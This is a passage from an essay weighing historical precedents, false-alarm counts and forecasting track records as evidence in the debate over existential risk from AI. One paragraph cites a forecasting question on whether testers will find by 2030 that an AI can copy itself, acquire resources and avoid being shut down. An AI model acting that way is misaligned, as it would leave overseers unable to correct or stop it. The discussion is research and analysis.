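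Statisticians often reject a value of p if it would make what happened less than 5% likely. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3.6%, and the usual shortcut, three divided by the number of years, gives 3.7%. So the record doesn't rule out a yearly risk of up to about 3.7% at the 95% level.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
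|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | More than 99.9% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war was 1%, the world had a 44% chance of avoiding one until now. The risk could therefore have been serious without being enormous, a possibility Mueller leaves out when he argues that either the risks were exaggerated or we are the luckiest people in history.

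The record is strong evidence against the most extreme forecasts. If Snow's "certainty" means a 99% chance within ten years, the yearly risk would have been about 37%, and ten quiet years would have had a 1% chance. But the record is only weak evidence about which of the more moderate views is right. Someone who in 1945 thought yearly risks of 0.1% and 1% equally likely should, after 81 quiet years, give the lower figure a probability of 68%, up from 50%.

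The risk has not been constant. It was surely higher in October 1962 than in October 1995, and past calm does not limit the risk in a new crisis. Kent makes a related point about the difference between a bound, which is the largest a risk could be, and an estimate of its probable size. Physicists had calculated that a new particle collider had less than a 2-in-100-million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years, and inferred that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period. Similarly, 3.7% is only the highest constant risk that the record allows, and the true figure could be far lower.

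A disaster that killed everyone would also leave nobody to record it, so people who look back will always find that it never happened, however large the risk was. The atmosphere's survival through some 2,000 nuclear tests is therefore weak evidence that it could not burn, and that conclusion has to rest on the calculations.

This objection matters much less for nuclear use in war, because most such wars would leave people to record them. In a hundred identical worlds with a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, about 44 would have had none after 81 years. If each war killed half of its world's population, 61% of all living people would be in those 44 worlds. The share would be 89% if each war killed nine in ten people, and 100% if it killed everyone. Philosophers dispute whether counting people in this way is right. Even if it is, a war that began with a few bombs and killed a small part of humanity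 would leave billions of witnesses, so the limit of about 3.7% still holds for nuclear use in general, though not for a war that leaves no survivors.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Some critics think comparing AI to nuclear war is misleading, however likely nuclear war was. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* objects to the May 2023 statement that grouped extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It argues that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict, and says AI is already causing such damage through disinformation and polarization.

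The statement only ranks the dangers as priorities and does not claim that AI would act as suddenly as a bomb. But the objection is a fair criticism of anyone who pictures AI risk as a single explosion. Comparing AI to nuclear winter also has a drawback for people who want precise forecasts, since estimates of that danger still vary very widely after forty years of research.

In *Strange Stability*, the social scientist J. Nathan Matias (2026) considers who benefits from warnings, and discusses the historian Benjamin Wilson's new book of the same name. Wilson describes how Cold War experts gained money and influence by advising governments on weapons while also working for the weapons' makers. Governments had little experience of nuclear war, so they depended on experts' speculation. Matias suspects that some prominent people who warn of an AI apocalypse want a similar arrangement, and that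 their warnings draw attention away from harms people can already see.

Others treat AI and nuclear weapons as connected dangers. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, report that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July and warned that combining the two is eroding human control over existential decisions. This warning concerns AI's effect on nuclear risk, so it does not depend on an analogy between them. The false alarm of 1983 is direct evidence here, since a machine signalled an attack and a person doubted it.

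Matias is right that readers should ask who pays an expert, but the answer does not tell them whether a warning is sound. By Wilson's account, Bethe had contracts with weapons makers while he was publicly criticizing a weapons programme. He also saw early on that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

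## How each side picks its precedents, and what a precedent can prove

In a 2024 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that people keep arguing AI won't turn out badly because some earlier worry didn't come true. The earlier worry is usually overpopulation or global cooling, but this time it was coffee. He compares the argument to hearing that somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, and concluding that AI must also be a kind of fish.

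Then he noticed that he had accepted an argument of the same form from his own side. Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Put unkindly, the argument is that people wrongly called one thing impossible, so superintelligent AI is possible. Both arguments draw a conclusion about AI from one person's mistake.

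Both examples are less clear-cut than they sound. Alexander notes that kings feared coffee houses would lead to revolution, and that people who met in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Rutherford was talking about the means available in 1933, and Szilard knew of no element that would sustain the reaction. Even if both examples fit perfectly, it would still be unclear what such examples are supposed to prove.

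### What an example might be for

An example might prove that something can happen. Alexander thinks this achieves little, because it refutes only people who are completely certain, and few are. Someone who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to become less confident after hearing about a winner. But he grants that a counterexample can show that a line of argument sometimes fails, which forces people to find a better one.

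The familiar precedents are still useful as counterexamples to general rules. Anyone who argues that exponential growth must lead to disaster has to explain why the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted didn't happen. Anyone who argues that a technology must be decades away because nobody has demonstrated it has to explain nuclear fission, which went from discovery to bomb in under seven years. Neither example gives a probability for AI.

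An example might also remind people of a pattern they already know. People cite coffee to recall the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and Rutherford to recall the experts who said that heavier-than-air machines would never fly. But other examples show the opposite. People worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, and the experts who called perpetual motion impossible were right. To use the pattern, a skeptic would have to count cases and show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, which the people who bring up coffee don't do. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this and that it may be impossible, and he admits that insisting on it would eliminate more than 90% of discussion.

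He makes the same complaint about appeals to bias. If one person says that humans worry too much, another can say that they ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Psychologists have measured particular errors, such as expecting straight-line growth, but we can't infer from those errors which way a whole public debate leans.

Finally, an example might be one weak piece of evidence among many. Somebody who thinks Russia will win its war with Ukraine can write an article about Russia's good tanks without claiming that the tanks prove it. Alexander answers that the value of such evidence depends on how the writer found it. Suppose a hundred aspects of a war matter as much as tanks. If the writer went looking for Russian advantages, the article shows only that Russia leads in at least one of the hundred, which everybody would have guessed. If the writer picked an aspect at random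 and Russia led in it, readers should become slightly more confident that Russia will win. This defence is sound, and simple arithmetic can make it precise.

### How far one example should move a belief

Probability theory measures the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of hearing this example if the claim is true / chance of hearing it if the claim is false

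odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4. An example with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however vivid it is.

In a hypothetical case, a reader thinks it equally likely that 90% or 50% of past warnings about new dangers were false alarms, and so gives the next warning a 30% chance of being sound. The reader then learns that a past warning, drawn at random, was a false alarm. That result is 1.8 times as likely if the false-alarm rate is 90% as it is if the rate is 50%. The probability that the rate is 90% therefore rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance that the next warning is sound falls from 30% to 24%.

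Suppose instead that a skeptic looks through m past warnings for a false alarm and tells the reader about one. The skeptic will come back with an example unless every one of the m warnings was sound, so

likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.1^m) / (1 − 0.5^m)

| Warnings the skeptic could choose from | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the next warning is sound, after hearing the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random draw) | 1.8 | 24.3% |
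| 2 | 1.32 | 27.2% |
| 5 | 1.03 | 29.7% |
| 10 | 1.001 | 30.0% |

With ten warnings to choose from, the example is true but practically worthless as evidence. A proponent's example of a sound warning that people ignored keeps some value until the list is longer, because such cases are rare on one of the two views. Choosing from ten warnings still gives a ratio of about 1.5 in the proponent's favour, but choosing from fifty reduces it to 1.005, and both sides have far more than fifty historical warnings to choose from.

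A fair sample would be much stronger evidence. If somebody drew twenty warnings at random and eighteen were false alarms, the ratio would be about 1,570, and the reader could be nearly certain of the 90% view. Even then, the next warning would have a 10% chance of being sound, if it resembled the others. That is about eighty times the 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe that a group of AI skeptics settled on in 2023. The two figures measure different things, since a sound warning need not be a warning of extinction. But an estimate as low as 0.12% still needs some reason beyond the record of false alarms, such as how hard it would be to kill everyone.

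The formula also wrongly treats warnings as interchangeable. A deliberately chosen precedent can still be informative if it shares a cause with the AI case. People cut their contacts in March 2020 because they could see the deaths, which is some evidence about AI dangers that would also be visible, even though skeptics chose the example. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the causes are, and counting cases doesn't measure that similarity.

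### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

A count close to the one Alexander wanted exists for health and environmental regulation. People there argue over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious suspected danger before they have proof. Critics say it leads to rules against dangers that don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged cases of this and accepted four as genuine.

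Two of them, Hansen and Tickner, explain the method in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. The agency's first volume on the subject had covered only ignored warnings. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. By the arithmetic above, a motivated search that finds no examples is far stronger evidence than one that finds a single example. However, nobody knows how hard the representatives looked, and the editors judged which examples were suitable.

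To find the 88 cases, the researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A handful of books supplied most of the cases. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The researchers relied first on international panels such as those of the World Health Organization, then on national agencies, then on their own reading of journals, and they usually rejected a case when experts disagreed.

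| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People worried, but regulators did nothing | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics looked at one harm and ignored others | Nuclear power |
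| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Removing one danger would have created another | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Both conditions met | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the researchers accepted the 1976 swine flu programme, the slow approval of food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra American corn because officials expected a crop disease to ruin much of the harvest. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and officials had no way to rule out the same effect in people. The crop disease returned, as officials had predicted, but did much less damage than the year before.

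Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but their numbers don't support this. They started from a list of 88 alleged false alarms, so they can say how many of the allegations hold up, but not what share of all warnings were false. The ignored dangers came from a book whose editors had picked cases because the dangers were ignored. Their count of 4 confirmed false alarms is also a minimum, because 32 cases were undecided. If all 32 turned out to be harmless, the count would be 36.

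The definition also excludes cases that matter to the AI debate. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it frightened parents out of vaccinating their children, but it doesn't count here because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. The researchers excluded coffee for the same reason, though it was also on the list for a suspected link with pancreatic cancer.

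Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to the criteria. He complained that the researchers called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. They sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and sometimes treated a statistical association as a known cause. Under such criteria, he wrote, "even nonexistent and unknown risks" can count as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

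Cox has a point, because the researchers needed high confidence to call something harmless, but only a hazard and some exposure to call it a real risk. Their 28 real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators regard as generally safe. But they also include damage to the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke, so his objection could rule out only some of them. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but stand by their main finding. The list shows that people who compile false alarms often include real dangers, which is a reason to check a skeptic's examples one at a time.

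Neither the original count nor a stricter one along Cox's lines gives a base rate for catastrophes. Scientists could feed saccharin to rats, compare users with non-users, and revise their verdict over several decades, but nobody can do this with a disaster that happens once. Hansen and Tickner say that people can catch over-regulation quickly, and in 1976 everyone could see within a year that the virus had not spread. But if governments halted advanced AI and no catastrophe followed, people still wouldn't know whether the halt had been necessary.

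### When a warning is half right

Acid rain shows another difficulty with any count. Hansen and Tickner call it a real risk because it damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests in the mountains of the eastern United States. Someone who remembers warnings of dying forests everywhere might call it a false alarm. They can agree on the damage and still disagree about how much of the predicted harm has to occur for a warning to count as correct.

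*The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 post by the blogger algon33, uses a generous standard to judge whether past warnings came true. Skeptics like to list people who feared coffee shops, mechanical looms, television and even writing, which Socrates thought would weaken memory. algon33 replies that coffee shops did breed revolution, looms did put textile workers out of work, and people did stop memorizing epic poems. algon33 still thinks these inventions were worth having, but adds that the ancients might find modern life greatly impoverished.

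This is a useful correction to the skeptics' list, although the blogger asserts some entries without evidence, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. It also works only because the blogger ignores the size of the harm. By the blogger's own account, people predicted that coffee shops would destroy society, when a better forecast would have been that they would attract rebels. People in the AI dispute disagree mostly about the size of the harm, and a warning of extinction would be badly wrong if the result were only widespread unemployment.

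Ben Landau-Taylor scores by size and reaches the opposite conclusion. His April 2026 Palladium article, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, traces popular fears that technology will end civilization back to the First World War. He finds none during the Industrial Revolution. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. Since 1918 he finds one fear after another: ever deadlier weapons, nuclear blasts, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI.

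He describes a common life cycle for such fears. Intellectuals conclude, usually correctly, that something would destroy civilization if it went far enough. Some of them then paint a vivid picture of this happening within a decade or two, on much looser reasoning, and activists and journalists drop the remaining caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. If the fear of AI that took off with ChatGPT in 2022 follows the same course, it will fade between about 2042 and 2052.

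He thinks the weak point is always an unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "soon". It is fair to test any warning for this leap, though Szilard would have failed the test in 1933. The life cycle itself is much weaker evidence against a warning, because a sound warning would also begin with specialists, reach the public in a simplified form and attract activists. The pattern is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

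Some of the prophecies Landau-Taylor counts as failures are also debatable. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said the next war would wipe out European civilization, mostly through air attacks. Landau-Taylor points out that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilization, but right to expect that aircraft would devastate cities. On pollution, Landau-Taylor writes that rich countries made industry install cleaner technology during the 1970s and mostly solved the problem. If public alarm helped bring in those rules, the warning helped prevent what it predicted and shouldn't count as a plain failure.

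One of his examples, the Canadian wildfire smoke of 2017, supports the theory of nuclear winter because it rose into the stratosphere, but Palladium cites it against the theory because it cleared much faster than the models predicted.

Even if all eight of the fears before AI were failures, and each had the same chance of ending civilization, eight survivals in a row would leave room for a risk of up to 31% each time at the 95% confidence level. The years without nuclear war also leave room for a sizeable risk. And global warming and the risk of nuclear war aren't over. Landau-Taylor thinks the technology of 2026 isn't especially close to destroying civilization, but he doesn't claim that the list refutes the case for AI risk. He says that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, and that the power to destroy grows over time.

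### What eight weeks of argument changed

If precedents and arguments were strong evidence, people who exchanged them for long enough should come closer to agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate between skeptics and concerned experts tested this, and after eight weeks neither group's median forecast had moved far.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They debated on a forum and in one-to-one video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator, and most of the skeptics attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Yet the averages moved about as little as the medians did. The concerned group's mean fell from 28.4% to 23.8%, and the skeptics' mean also fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%. The most worried skeptic finished at 2%, close to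 the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.75, and the skeptics' rise from 0.10% to 0.12% corresponds to a ratio of 1.2. Moving somebody from 0.10% to 25% would take a ratio of about 333, or roughly ten independent examples that all point the same way, each as strong as the random draw described earlier.

Even this small change owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said that governments or the public had begun to take the risk more seriously after GPT-4 was released, shortly before the project. Only one cited a precedent, after learning more about how often other species died out when humans appeared. The version published in *Risk Analysis*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration".

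Opponents who work together often shift their views modestly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had tried such collaboration. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, since at the end each group could summarize the other's best arguments much as that group would have. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what prominent optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces the dispute mainly to different causal models and forecasts rather than different morals.

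The two groups started from different precedents. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what humans had done to other species. The assumption of slow change had a large effect on the forecasts. The concerned group gave a median probability of 43% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Even the lowest estimate in the concerned group was above the highest among the skeptics. But the assumption mostly led the skeptics to expect serious harm from AI later, rather than to rule it out. Participants also estimated when AI might first cause extinction, halve the human population, or make life miserable for the average person.

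| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%. The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, and much of their disagreement about this century is about speed.

The skeptics also tended to distrust arguments with many steps. One of them thought the concerned group spent its time on theories that would have little bearing on reality, and gave the Y2K computer bug as the example. Steven Novella had used Y2K for the opposite purpose, as a disaster that programmers prevented. Here too the skeptics were assuming a base rate, that long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. This is plausible, but none of them gave a count to support it.

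Both groups also argued that an outcome is less likely when it requires many steps. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If survival needs five independent things to go right and each has a 90% chance, the chance of disaster is 41%. The two sides therefore have to settle which outcome would happen by default before multiplying the probabilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that when the skeptics listed the concerned group's best points, they left out its version of this argument.

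Another reader suggested that the concerned group needed longer arguments because it was arguing against precedent. No technology has ever killed everyone, so a skeptic can point to the record, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. A third reader accepted this but said it didn't make long arguments more reliable. That reader wrote that an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade people with an excellent forecasting record.

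The strength of that last point depends on how the skeptics would have treated a sound argument. If they discount every argument with many steps, they will resist good and bad ones about equally, and we can learn little from their resistance. But Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics would respond to demonstrations. One of the most informative questions for narrowing the gap between the two groups' forecasts was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the skeptics' estimates, while the lack of one would lower the concerned group's. The participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 for a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

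## Which features separated good forecasts from bad ones

The five checks are whether a forecast had a measured driver, a short horizon, an allowance for feedbacks, few unproven steps and a specific, dated claim. The table applies them to eight individual forecasts rather than to whole episodes, because Ehrlich was right about population and wrong about famine in the same book. A dash means the check does not apply. A forecast stated as a probability counts as right if it gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance.

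| Forecast | Measured driver | Short horizon | Feedbacks accounted for | Few unproven steps | Specific dated claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases: 97% chance of no more than 200,000 within a month (superforecasters, February 2020) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| COVID-19 deaths: 66% chance of more than 100,000 in the US by the end of the year (disease modellers, March 2020) | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Right |
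| World population doubling every 37 years (Ehrlich, 1968) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Right for about 30 years |
| Hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s (Ehrlich, 1968) | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
| A nuclear chain reaction is possible (Szilard, 1933) | No | – | – | Partly | No | Right |
| A demonstration fusion reactor in the mid-1990s (US Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s) | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
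| 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975 (Kennedy, 1963) | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Wrong |
| Some nuclear bombs going off by 1970 (Snow, 1960) | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Wrong |

### Reasons for the marks

Only the population forecast was based on a cause that had been fully measured, because censuses had counted people and recorded their ages. The superforecasters had case counts, but more than half the cases outside China came from one ship. The modellers had estimates of how deadly the virus was but did not know how many people had it. Ehrlich's evidence that food was falling behind population growth came from a few harvests. Fusion researchers could measure their plasmas but had to make assumptions about their budgets. Officials could judge which countries were able to build a nuclear bomb, but not which would choose to. Szilard knew of no element that would sustain a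 chain reaction. Snow could count warheads but could not measure the chance that one would go off.

The marks for horizon are based on doubling times rather than years. Thirty years was less than one doubling of the world's population, and the famines predicted for the 1970s were due even sooner. The number of nuclear powers had taken 11 years to double from two to four, so Kennedy was looking about one doubling ahead, as was Snow if we count warheads. The superforecasters' one-month horizon was borderline, covering four or five doublings at the pace they had seen and seven in the end. The year-end death toll and the fusion reactor were both dozens of doublings away. Szilard's claim had no time horizon.

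Ehrlich gets a Yes for feedbacks on population because the parents of the next generation had already been born, so a fall in family size would take decades to matter. He gets a No on famine for discounting the new wheat. The fusion planners assumed Congress would keep paying, and Snow left out the locks and safeguards that fear of accidents would encourage. Three forecasts are borderline. China had shown that drastic measures could stop the virus, but nobody knew whether other countries would copy them in time. The modellers' wide ranges left room for strong and weak responses. Kennedy allowed for successful diplomacy but not for countries deciding on their own that they didn't want a bomb. Szilard gets a dash because no human response could change whether an element releases enough neutrons.

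The forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths, and of population, were about either a growing quantity or a share of it. The famine forecast also required governments to fail to get food to hungry people. A fusion reactor needed materials that nobody had tested, and Kennedy's figure required at least eleven more governments to decide to build a bomb and succeed. Szilard's whole argument depended on one unproven step. Snow's forecast required only one of thousands of weapons to explode by accident, but no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

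The last check is the easiest to mark. Four forecasts named an outcome and a date. Ehrlich gave a doubling time for population instead of a figure for a particular year, and Kennedy and Snow each attached a condition that could excuse a miss. Szilard gave no date.

### What the table suggests

A forecast's total marks don't reliably show whether it was right. If a Yes counts as 1 and a Partly as a half, the superforecasters' failed forecast has the second-highest total (3.5), and Szilard's correct one has the lowest (0.5). Three of the four forecasts with a full mark for a specific date failed. Naming a date makes it possible to catch a forecaster's mistake, but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. A short horizon wasn't enough either, since three of the four forecasts that looked a doubling or less ahead failed because of other problems.

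The checks on feedbacks and unproven steps do better. The four forecasts with a No on either check all failed, and three of the other four came true, so the pair sorts seven of the eight correctly. This could be luck. A rule that tossed a coin for each forecast would do at least that well only about 3.5% of the time, but the five checks can be used singly or in ten pairs, and the chance that at least one of fifteen coin-tossing rules would do as well is about 42%. Expecting every forecast to fail would have got five of the eight right.

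The marks may also reflect hindsight, especially on the two checks that seem to work. Everyone now knows that short wheat raised harvests, but in 1968 a fair marker might have given Ehrlich a Partly just for discussing the new grains. Changing the mark for Szilard's one missing step from Partly to No would lower the best rule's score from seven to six. The eight forecasts come from only four episodes, and people who knew how those episodes ended chose both the forecasts and the checks. The table can therefore suggest hypotheses about forecasting, but testing them requires other cases.

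These cases refute the common claim that exponential growth is always underestimated, since one clear exception is enough. The superforecasters did underestimate it, but Ehrlich's extrapolation of population was accurate for decades, and extending the March 2020 doubling time by another month would have overestimated COVID-19 cases about ninefold. Ehrlich's mistaken famine forecast was also based on population growth, and the output of experimental fusion machines was growing exponentially while the expected date of a power station slipped. Both right and wrong forecasts involved exponential growth, so it cannot be what separates them.

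The table also contradicts the claim that forecasts of doom are always wrong. The disease modellers expected a terrible year, and it was worse than most of them thought. The superforecasters made the only reassuring forecast in the table, and it failed. The table supports a much narrower claim, that the three forecasts of famine, rapid proliferation and nuclear explosions were too pessimistic and that each got a No for feedbacks, unproven steps or both.

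Always betting against the experts would have worked for famine but not for the pandemic. The experts who agreed with Ehrlich about food were too alarmed, whereas the modellers were right to take COVID-19 seriously in March 2020. Rutherford is the standard example for people who say that experts always dismiss what turns out to be real, but several physicists saw the possibility of a chain reaction within weeks of learning about fission.

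### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock collected better evidence on long-range forecasts decades ago, and it took until 2022 to come due. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same thing, along with 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. Some of the forecasters specialized in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored the answers with the Brier score:

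Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 COVID-19 cases, and modellers gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths. Both events happened, so the superforecasters' forecast scores 0.94 and the modellers' scores 0.12.

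The base rate columns below show the score a forecaster would have received by using the actual frequency of such events as the probability for every country. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so this is a demanding standard.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: specialists | Proliferation: generalists | Proliferation: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: base rate |
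|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists forecast nuclear proliferation better than generalists did, but they were no better at forecasting border changes. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% and generalists 52%. For countries that did not, specialists gave 9% and generalists 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for generalists. Tetlock and his colleagues had instead expected proliferation specialists to exaggerate the danger, since it makes their field look important. Both groups still expected somewhat too much proliferation over 25 years, as Kennedy had.

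This success depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries that changed their status. Tetlock and colleagues argue that the specialists' advantage did not come only from ruling out easy cases such as Sweden, because they kept it on the three countries that did go nuclear.

Tetlock and his colleagues suggest that knowledge helped specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes because the engineering needed for a bomb rests on much better-defined principles than the politics of secession. That fits the check on measured drivers. One specialist's reasoning from 1997 also fits the check on feedbacks: many states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and sanctions would not overcome nationalism in South Asia and North Korea. The researchers think four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgments: whether a country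 has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure could make it stop. The last two concern counteracting responses, which is encouraging for the check on feedbacks, but nobody has tested whether forecasters who ask these questions do better.

The study gives clearer support to the check on horizon. Forecasters' errors grew with time in both subjects, but so did the base rate's, because more happens in 25 years than in ten. Comparing forecasters with the base rate is therefore fairer. The proliferation specialists' error was lower than the base rate's by about two-thirds at ten years and by half at 25. On borders, forecasters' error was lower by about a third at ten years and an eighth at 25. Their advantage shrank in both subjects, but it shrank more on borders, which they understood less well.

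In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years, 11% for 25 and 40% for 100. These all imply a risk of roughly 0.5% a year, which is consistent with no nuclear weapon having been used in combat since 1945. The generalists gave higher figures for the first 25 years, so they scored worse when no weapon was used. But a single use before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73.

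The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and the period was fairly calm. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round very small chances down to zero. Of all answers, 65% were zero. The results therefore cannot show who is good at telling a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

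### Collections of old technology forecasts

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, extracted forecasts from old documents and checked them. They looked at nine features of each forecast, including where it came from and how mature the technology was. Only two had a statistically significant effect on accuracy: forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate than those from qualitative methods, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones.

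The same team later enlarged its sample, extracting 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verifying 1,055, up from 310 in the first round, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical trends were best at predicting when. Fusion fits this pattern well, since physicists were right that they could achieve it in a laboratory but wrong for decades about the date. Nuclear proliferation does too. Between 1945 and 1960, a new country joined the United States as a nuclear power every five years on average. At that pace, there would have been seven nuclear powers by 1975, which is the actual number. With so few countries, the exact match is partly luck, but the trend was far closer than Kennedy's forecast of 15 or 20.

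*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts looking ten or more years ahead about the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources, as well as technology. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth*, which warned about resources running out. The final analysis used 423 of the 761 forecasts that were precise enough to check. Trend analysis again beat expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy were the worst. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which is more evidence against any rule that people always underestimate change.

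Mullins, however, found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20. This seems to contradict both Tetlock's study and the earlier work on technology. The difference may arise partly because most of the loss of accuracy comes in the first ten years, which this sample leaves out. The scoring rule probably matters too. A forecast counted as a success if it missed the date by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. This extra leniency for longer forecasts can hide a real decline in accuracy. The fusion forecasts fail even under this rule. In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that fusion would be scientifically feasible by 1980. The rule would have allowed until late 1982, but feasibility wasn't shown until 2022.

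Accuracy also depended on the subject of the forecast. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that a panel later judged fewer than half of these forecasts to have been good and timely, compared with about 80% of those in computers and communication. Albright attributes the higher rate to long trends of rising capability and falling cost that were already visible in 1967 and then continued. Fye's team also found that forecasts about computers did better than average.

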